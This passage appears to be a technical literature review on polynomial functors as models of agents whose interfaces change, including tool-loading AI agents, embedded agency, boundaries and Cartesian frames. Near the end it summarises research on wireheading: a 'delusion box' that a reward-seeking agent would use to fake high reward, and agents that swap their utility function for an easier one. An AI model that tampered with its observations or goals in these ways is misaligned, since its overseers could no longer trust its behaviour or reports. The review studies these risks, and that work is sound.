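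Like Smithe's controllers, a machine that answers calls on p runs on the fixed interface [p, y], so it must accept every call in every state. A precondition cannot fully make up for this, because it depends only on the call's argument. For example, it could not directly forbid a user from sending the file reader a new range while the reader is busy.

An appendix sketches an extension in which a program can call two modules at once. If the modules have interfaces p and q, the combined interface is p + q + (p ⊗ q), so a call goes to one module, to the other or to both. A specification for p ⊗ q can relate the two modules, for example by requiring that one module's output not depend on the other's input.

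*Matching-Logic-Based Understanding of Polynomial Functors and their Initial/Final Models Revisited* (Lucanu, 2026) describes the behaviour trees, instead of the programs, in matching logic. This logic is the basis of the K Framework, a toolkit for defining programming languages and the properties of their programs. Lucanu gives axioms for the behaviour trees of any polynomial and proves that every model of the axioms contains exactly those trees, relative to the model's own sets of positions and directions. A model could still have two positions where the designer intended one, so the designer needs further axioms to fix these sets. Lucanu supplies such axioms for sets including finite ones, which would cover the eyelid robot. The theory also allows positions with no directions. However, the worked examples are lists and Moore machines, and a Moore machine has a fixed interface.

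### Web pages as positions

User interfaces fit the definition of a polynomial more naturally, since a user can click only on buttons that the page shows. Breiner (2024), in *Polynomial Interfaces*, a talk at the Topos Institute, uses Elm, a language for building web pages. An Elm program has a set of states, a set Msg of messages and two functions:

- "view" gives the page to show in each state, with a message attached to each thing the user can do there;
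- "update" gives the next state from the current state and a message.

Breiner treats pages as the values of a polynomial functor called Html. Its positions are pages without their messages, and the directions at a page are the user's possible actions on it. The view function goes from states to Html(Msg). Replacing each message on the page with the state that the update function would produce from it gives a function from states to Html(State). This function is a coalgebra, so an Elm program is a dependent dynamical system.

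One of Breiner's examples is a counter that shows 42 and has two buttons, which take it to 43 or 41. Its interface is fixed because both buttons are always there. If the counter could not go below zero, a designer might hide the minus button at 0, and the interface would become

{0}y^{plus} + {1, 2, 3, …}y^{plus, minus}.

The user would then have a changing interface, but the programmer would still have a fixed one, because the update function accepts any message in any state. It must therefore define what "minus" does at 0. Elm programs in effect pad their interfaces, as a sceptic about polynomials would recommend.

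Breiner's other main example is a text field with a submit button. Its state is a pair of strings, the displayed text and the draft. Each message is either a string recording what the user has typed or a signal to submit the draft, so the messages form the sum Str + 1, where Str is the set of strings. Breiner's example of a parallel product is a keyboard and a mouse, which receive input simultaneously.

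Like Lynch's account of installation wizards, these explain existing practice. The talk included demonstrations in Elm and in a tool called Semagrams, but Breiner's slides contain no evidence about whether the polynomial description helped anyone write better software.

### Another meaning of "polynomial functor"

Polynomial functors have also appeared in work on AI agents, though not always in the same sense. Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, breaks transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, into elementary operations and studies how these fit together. Wang defines three classes of functor:

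- simple polynomial functors, built from constants and the identity by products and sums;
- exponent polynomial functors, which also allow powers with a constant exponent;
- Kripke polynomial functors, which also allow the set of all subsets.

This is the related notion from coalgebraic logic, which studies how to reason about coalgebras. Lucanu shows that on ordinary sets, the simple and exponent classes contain only polynomials in the sense of positions and directions, by rewriting each construction in that form. The Kripke class is larger because it includes the functor that sends a set to its set of subsets, which is not a polynomial. A one-element set has two subsets, so a polynomial for subsets would need two positions. The empty set has one subset, so exactly one of those positions would have no directions, and the polynomial would have the form 1 + y^A. A two-element set has four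 subsets, so 2^A would have to contain three elements, which is impossible for any A.

Wang's functors also act on collections of labelled steps with an execution order, rather than on plain sets. Wang uses them to define when two systems behave alike. These definitions do not separate an agent's outputs from the inputs it accepts at each output, so they have little bearing on changing interfaces.

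### Agents and genes

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) models a gene as a polynomial whose positions are the proteins it can express and whose directions are the regulatory signals it can receive at each position. An agent's capability, such as using a tool, is likewise a polynomial whose positions are actions or messages and whose directions are the observations available after each. Banu then applies patterns from biology to software agents built on language models. For example, an agent that checks another's output plays a role like that of a protein that helps other proteins fold.

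Banu says the match is between descriptions of interfaces and does not extend to mechanisms, speeds or patterns of failure. Even between interfaces the match is weak, because the proof consists of writing both definitions in the form Σ y^p[i], which a thermostat or a coin jar also has. Two polynomials of this form can have different numbers of positions and directions, so the result does not identify any particular gene with a particular agent. It lets a designer try a biological pattern in software but gives no reason to expect the pattern to work.

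The polynomial matters more in Banu's treatment of budgets. An agent's state includes the number of tokens (units of text) it can still process, and the agent stops when it has too few left for its next step. Its interface therefore gains a position with no directions, as in Lynch's wizards. If every step uses at least 50 tokens and the agent starts with 1,000, it can take at most 20 steps. The bound fails if the agent can refill its budget or take steps that use no tokens.

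### Tools that come and go

Banu's software also covers agents whose tools change while they run. An agent can load a tool from a registry and release it later. Suppose an agent can reply to a user, who then sends a message from a set M, or run a search, which returns a result from a set R. If it loads a calculator, its interface changes from

{reply}y^M + {search}y^R to {reply}y^M + {search}y^R + {calculate}y^ℝ.

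Each tool lists the capabilities it requires, and an agent can load the tool only if it is permitted all of them. For instance, an agent that may only read files cannot load a tool that needs network access. A tool can also require the agent to have reached a minimum stage of development. The agent's stage depends on how much of its operating budget it has used and never goes backwards. Banu specified the rules for stages and capabilities in TLA+, a language for stating and checking properties of systems.

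This is close to what polynomial trees describe, since a successful request to load a tool selects a larger interface, but Banu does not use them. The paper writes the change with the symbol ◁, which here means plugging a tool into an agent, not the composition product.

The published Python code uses polynomials less than the theory does. Its general class for state machines has one type for states, one for inputs and one for outputs, so every machine built with it is a Moore machine. These types don't record that a search returns search results and a calculation returns a number. The wiring between agents has types, such as text, image and tool call, and the software rejects connections between ports of different types, but ordinary type checking can do this without polynomials.

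The library can also compare two machines by giving both the same sequence of inputs and reporting where their outputs differ. Agreement proves little, because the test follows only one branch of each behaviour tree. For example, a sequence that begins with a glare cannot distinguish an eyelid robot in "tracking" from one in "dead", since both cameras are dead from then on.

### What Banu measured

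The software comes with 1,813 tests and 116 examples. Banu also ran simulations with 100 random seeds, including simulations on damaged JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data.

| Task | Simple method | Success | Banu's method | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read damaged JSON | strict parsing | 5.5% | a series of repair strategies | 56.2% |
| The same, with formats from a public tool-use benchmark | strict parsing | 4.9% | a series of repair strategies | 56.9% |
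| Recover from malformed output | retry blindly | 68.0% | retry with the error message | 99.6% |

Another simulation changed some agents' behaviour as if an attacker had taken them over. The detector caught all of them and raised false alarms in 0.4% of cases. Banu presents these results as checks that the components work as designed, not as estimates of how often real systems fail. The results are not evidence about polynomials in particular, since a program that repairs JSON works equally well whatever notation describes its interface. None of the simulations tests tool loading.

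Banu also tried real language models. The framework's guidance raised output quality by 6.2% in pipelines of several stages but had no effect on single agents. In another experiment, Banu searched for better configurations of a group of agents. Changes proposed by a language model scored 0.49, and random changes scored 0.44. When the search could also alter the wiring between agents, the language model's score fell to 0.36 and the score for random changes rose to 0.60. Banu concludes that the biological ideas are useful for organising code but do not provide a better search method.

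The pipeline result comes closest to testing the whole framework, but it comes from comparing guided pipelines with unguided ones, and the guidance includes much besides polynomials. None of these works compares an agent built on polynomial interfaces with an ordinary agent on the same task. A direct test could give two agents the same model and the same changing set of tools. One agent's interface would offer only the currently available tools, while the other's would always list every tool and return an error for those it could not use. Counting each agent's invalid calls and completed tasks would show whether the changing interface helps.

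## Does any of this capture an agent that modifies its own interface?

When one of Banu's agents loads a tool, the agent makes the request, but a programmer wrote the registry of tools and the rules for loading them. In a polynomial model, a change of interface likewise comes partly from the agent's output, partly from the input it receives, and partly from choices the modeller made before the run. The table below shows these three parts for five changes to the eyelid robot.

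| Change | Construction | Who makes the change | What the modeller fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing its eyes | one polynomial, y⁴ + y | the robot, through its output | both lid positions and their inputs |
| rewiring a connection | a lens that depends on positions, or a system on [p, q] | the connected systems, or the system that chooses the wiring | the interfaces p and q, and so all lenses between them |
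| fitting a foreseen second camera | a polynomial tree | the robot's output "fit" and the input "ok" together | the two-camera interface and the exchange that leads to it |
| inventing a sensor nobody listed | none, or a tree that contains every finite interface | mostly the modeller | the allowed sizes, and a world with something new to detect |
| rewriting its own update rule | an ordinary system that stores the rule in its state | the update function, in response to an input | a higher rule that governs the rewriting |

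Closing the eyes is the clearest case of an agent changing what it can receive, although its surroundings still have some influence. In "watching", the robot closes its lid only after a glare.

Rewiring is less clearly the agent's own act. A system on [p, y] chooses what a system on p receives, and the lamp plays this role for the eyelid robot. To choose its own wiring, the robot needs the interface [p, p] ⊗ p, so that it outputs a lens as well as a lid position at each step. The evaluation map then applies this lens to the robot itself. One such lens leaves the lid position unchanged and swaps walls and doors in everything the robot sees. But the evaluation map also sends the original image to whatever system chose the lens. Here that system is the robot, so it receives both versions and can fool itself only if its update function ignores the original.

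### A sensor that nobody listed

One objection to all of these models is that the modeller specifies every possible interface from outside. The best reply uses the universe polynomial, which represents interfaces as data. On a large enough tree, the robot can show the code (5, 1) and replace its interface y⁴ + y with y⁵ + y.

However, a fifth input is useless unless something in the world can produce it. If we connect the new eye to the plain lamp, whose interface is 4y, the wiring gives the open eye one input for each of the lamp's four images, so at least one of the eye's five inputs never arrives. If the lamp can instead project a warm door or a cold door, its interface is 5y. The old eye's wiring sends both to "door", but the new eye can tell them apart. When the agent invents a sensor, then, a lens that separates two positions of the world replaces one that merges them. The modeller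 must have listed warm and cold doors before the run.

This reply covers sensors that are new to the robot but not sensors that are new to the modeller. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe distinguishes an agent's generative model from the "generative process" that produces its observations, and he allows the two to differ considerably. The robot's model could therefore leave out warm doors even if the process includes them. The robot's controller would still accept the fifth image, because a controller on [p, y] accepts every position of p. But if no hidden state in the model can produce that image, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so it can't give the robot a new belief. The definition doesn't specify what the robot should do then.

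A tree that contains every interface also loses much of what makes polynomials useful. The polynomial y⁴ + y rules out robots that react to images while their eyes are closed, but an interface that can turn into any other rules out very little. Other formalisms have a similar limit. Even in the π-calculus, where processes can create channels that nobody listed, the rules fix in advance what a process can do with a channel.

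### Rewriting the update rule

A robot can change its own rule if its state includes that rule. A robot that stores the rule and current state of any one of the 592,704 three-state robots has 592,704 × 3 = 1,778,112 states. At each step, it follows the stored rule, and a higher rule then keeps or replaces the stored one.

For example, the original robot ignores a glare when it is in "tracking". If the higher rule rewrites that entry the first time this happens, the next glare in "tracking" sends the robot to "resting". The robot seems to have learned to protect its eye. But an ordinary robot with six states, three used before the rewrite and three after it, has the same behaviour tree, so an outsider cannot tell which of the two robots rewrote its rule.

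The objection that behavioural equivalence hides internal changes is therefore correct. It applies even before we form the tree, because a coalgebra does not specify which part of a state is a rule. The distinction between rules and the rest of the state exists only in the modeller's labels.

Still, the tree contains any effect that a rewrite could have on the robot's output, but not how the rewrite happens or what resources it uses. A robot that rewrites its rule to compute the same results faster keeps the same tree, because each update takes one step however much computation it needs. *repl s a type signature for agents*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, models an agent and its environment as two machines that feed each other inputs. A commenter raised the same problem with this model, finding it unphysical that it allows unlimited computation without penalty.

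A modeller who cares about the stored rule can put it in the interface. If R is the set of rules, the interface R(y⁴ + y) shows the current rule as well as the lid position. Robots that store different rules therefore have different trees. A lens that drops the rule recovers the passer-by's view.

There is also a limit on how much of itself a robot can rewrite. A rule for n states chooses among at least two possibilities for each state, so there are at least 2ⁿ rules, which is always more than n. So no robot has enough states to store every rule for its own full set of states, and Cantor's theorem extends this to infinite sets. Computer programs avoid the problem because there are only countably many. A robot whose states are the natural numbers can store any program, including its own, but the interpreter that runs the programs stays fixed.

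### Where the boundary comes from

The constructions so far all start from a system that already has an interface. Smithe's *Polynomial Life* assumes that any active system has a boundary. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) questions this kind of starting point. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on and has no well-defined input and output channels. Emmy is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of parts, and she can reason about and improve herself.

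Their formal model of Alexei is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first one considers, and the guarantees based on that class no longer apply.

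Smithe's agents have a similar difficulty. If the model has finitely many hidden states, but at least two, the controller can hold infinitely many beliefs about them. The model can't have a separate hidden state for each belief, so an agent that models itself has to represent some different beliefs with the same state.

Polynomials let a modeller move a boundary. The robot's camera and controller can be two systems with a lens between them, or one system with a single interface. But combining systems is easier than separating them. Smithe points out that some systems on p ⊗ q do not come from one system on p and another on q. One example is a system of two eyelid robots side by side, in which the left lid closes whenever a glare reaches the right eye. This is a valid system on the combined interface, but no pair of separate robots behaves this way, because a separate left robot would never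 receive the right robot's input. Polynomials can describe systems that don't separate, but they offer no method for finding an agent inside a larger system.

Andrew Critch proposes a test for boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He starts with the complete state of the world and lets it evolve as a Markov chain, in which the future depends on the past only through the present. He then divides the state into four parts:

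- the viscera, which are the inside of the living system;
- the active boundary, through which the system affects the world;
- the passive boundary, through which the world affects the system;
- the environment.

If the division is right, the environment affects the inside only through the passive boundary. Critch measures departures from this with "infiltration", the information that passes from the environment directly into the viscera and the active boundary. "Exfiltration" measures the same failure in the outward direction. Suppose a light goes on and off at random, and a crack in the robot's case lets the light set one bit of the controller's memory. Each time it does, one bit of information infiltrates. If this happens at one step in ten, infiltration averages 0.1 bits per step and has a maximum of 1 bit. Critch allows either the average or the maximum as the overall measure.

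A polynomial interface cannot represent a small leak, because an influence is either one of the listed inputs or absent from the model. Critch's definition also requires the system to make decisions that preserve its boundary, while a dynamical system on a polynomial can destroy itself.

In Critch's example of a boundary that opens, two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA. He considers this a crossing but not a violation, because each cell's own decision rule led it to open. A polynomial tree can represent the difference. In one branch the cell shows "open" and then accepts DNA, and in another it shows "closed" and is punctured. Each branch can lead to a different next interface, whereas Critch's four sets of possible states stay the same. The passive boundary's set must therefore already include the states of an eye that grows later.

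Critch calls his construction an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once those variables are known, neither side gives any further information about the other. Demski (2023) argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that no such approach could work, but later withdrew the argument in response to a comment.

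Garrabrant and Critch also disagree about what the word "boundary" should cover. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant describes a world made of objects that each have a set of possible states. He uses "boundary" only for a division of the objects and "frame" for a way of factoring the states. Critch replies in a comment that social boundaries matter too, and that they often don't follow the division of matter into objects. The parallel product factors states, since a position of p ⊗ q is a pair of positions. It does not specify where either system is in space.

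### Regrouping an agent's options

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the division between agent and environment as one of many ways to describe the same world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of the agent's options, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment.

Suppose the robot is looking for a door that may be on its left or its right. It has one camera and can fit a second before it turns left or right. Fitting the second camera takes time, but the robot then finds the door whichever way it turns, whereas with one camera it finds the door only if it turns the correct way.

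| Robot's option | Door on the left | Door on the right |
|---|---|---|
| keep one camera, turn left | found early | not found |
| keep one camera, turn right | not found | found early |
| fit a second, turn left | found late | found late |
| fit a second, turn right | found late | found late |

The last two rows are identical. Garrabrant and his co-authors treat frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so the robot effectively has three options.

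We can split the robot into a "fitter", which decides about the camera, and a "turner", which decides on the direction. The fitter chooses between the top two rows and the bottom two. The turner needs one of 2 × 2 = 4 plans, each of which picks one row from each pair, such as "left with one camera, right with two". For the fitter, the turner is part of the environment, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 columns, one for each combination of plan and door location. Removing duplicate columns leaves two.

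| Fitter's option | Turner would turn towards the door | Turner would turn away |
|---|---|---|
| keep one camera | found early | not found |
| fit a second | found late | found late |

Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation externalizing, because it moves some of the agent's choices into the environment. The inverse operation is internalizing. An agent can also commit to some of its options. If the robot commits to keeping one camera, only the top two rows of the original table remain. The researchers also define subagents in general, and prove that every subagent can be obtained by a commitment followed by externalizing.

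Frames also handle new options more easily than Smithe's meta-agents do. In the 2021 paper, a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway discovers a country road. A map from the old frame to the new one sends each old road forward to itself and each kind of weather back to itself. The country road needs no counterpart in the old frame. Smithe's arrows can describe getting off a bicycle but not getting on, because each new action has to translate into an old one. But a map of frames only compares the two situations and does not describe the discovery as an event.

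Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* derives inputs and outputs from the table instead of assuming them. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. For example, someone who can't see the weather can only take an umbrella or leave it, while someone who sees the weather first can also take it only when it rains or only when it doesn't.

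Polynomials give the same count. The weather, with two positions and two possible responses to each, has the interface 2y², and there are 2² = 4 lenses from 2y² to y. Any polynomial p gives a frame with the lenses from p to y as rows and the positions of p as columns. Each cell contains the resulting exchange. A new sensor then adds rows to the frame.

Oddly, this definition implies that an agent cannot observe what it controls. Suppose the robot controls whether its lid is open. To observe the lid as well, it would need an option that closes the lid if it is open and opens it if it is closed, at the same moment, and no such option can exist. The polynomial model has separate steps, so the robot can respond to its own lid position at the next step.

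A frame by itself has no sequence of steps and no hidden state. To describe three rounds of the eyelid robot in a single frame, a modeller would need a row for each of its 104,994 three-round plans, and would then have to do further work to recover the order of events. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave adding probabilities to future work. They can merge detailed worlds into coarser ones, for instance by ignoring whether a door is warm, but the modeller has to supply the detailed worlds, just as the modeller has to supply the list of interfaces for a polynomial tree.

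Both approaches also assume that the agent could choose any of its options. *Embedded Agency* shows why this is a problem for an agent that can reason about its own program. Suppose such an agent can take either five dollars or ten. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It takes the five if it finds one where x is larger than y, and the ten otherwise.

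Given enough time to search, this agent takes the five. If it proves the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0", it takes the five, which makes the first half true. The second half is then also true, because its condition is false. The agent can work this out in advance, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

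The problem does not arise in a polynomial model, because the modeller lists what follows every input, including inputs that never arrive. In the environment's entry for "take 10", the agent gets 10. Emmy has no such list and would have to work out for herself what each action would lead to.

### Whether the agent wants the change

A robot that shows "fit" at random can gain a second camera just as well as one that planned to. Nothing in the interface says whether the robot foresees the change or wants it. The available reply is to add a generative model and a controller. A simple model of the robot's own equipment could have the interface

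p = {one camera}y^{look, fit} + {two cameras}y^{look}.

The controller's interface is then [p, y] = 2y², and its two positions correspond to the choice between looking and fitting the second camera while there is only one. Suppose the robot recognises one person per step with one camera and two with both, and each attempt to fit the second camera takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.7. With three steps left, looking every time gives 3 people, while trying once to fit the camera gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 on average, so the attempt is worthwhile. With two steps left, looking gives 2 and trying gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 on average, so looking is better.

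This controller foresees the change and has a reason to make it. But the reason comes from counting people, which is neither in p nor in Smithe's definition of an agent. Active inference would express that goal as a prior belief. Critch doubts the theory is the right account of living things. He thinks many organisms settle for good enough results, and that the more likely reason they exist is that they keep themselves working as decision-makers, not that they minimize surprise. Smithe's meta-agents would choose among whole models and interfaces, but he only sketches them.

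Formal work on self-modifying agents starts with the agent's goals. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent program how its observations change before they reach it. For the eyelid robot, this would be one of the 4⁴ = 256 lenses from its interface to that same interface that do not change the lid's position. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that seeks reward would use the box to make its reward look as high as possible, while an agent that seeks knowledge would not, because observations it has programmed teach it nothing about the world.

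The next year, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* went further by letting the environment run the agent's program and change it. The agent is then part of the environment's computation, so the paper's definition needs no permanent boundary between the two.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, 2016) compares three ways for an agent to evaluate the future when its actions can also choose its future policy or utility function. Suppose our robot expects to recognise 5 people if it keeps its current goal. It could instead adopt a goal that gives it a score of 10 for doing nothing, and would then recognise nobody.

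| How the robot evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | changes its goal |
| by its current one, ignoring that the change affects its later actions | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| by its current one, taking the effects into account | 5 | 0 | keeps its goal |

Everitt and his co-authors prove that only the third method makes the ability to self-modify harmless. Polynomial functors have no utility functions, so they provide no comparable result. But the agents in the 2016 paper always have the same actions and observations, so the paper does not cover an agent that gains a sensor.

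Combining the two would raise a new problem, because the robot would have to apply its current goal, which is about single images, to pairs of images in order to judge a second camera. A lens from the one-camera interface to the two-camera one includes such a translation, since it sends each of the 16 pairs back to one of the 4 images. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways to do this. If one camera shows a person and the other shows a wall, the choice of translation determines whether the robot has recognised anyone. Demski and Garrabrant list a general form of this problem, called "ontological crises", among the open questions of embedded agency. An agent faces one when it discovers that its goal uses different concepts from those that describe the real world.

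### Separate literatures

Demski, Garrabrant, Critch and critics of their work seem to have published no discussion of polynomial functors, even though Garrabrant taught Shapiro and Spivak about Kelly betting. Neither Smithe's 2024 paper nor Spivak's 2026 paper on polynomial trees cites Demski, Garrabrant or Critch. The closest link is the LessWrong post about agents and environments as machines. Its author thanks Spivak for help with the ideas and says a later post might cover the connection to polynomial functors.
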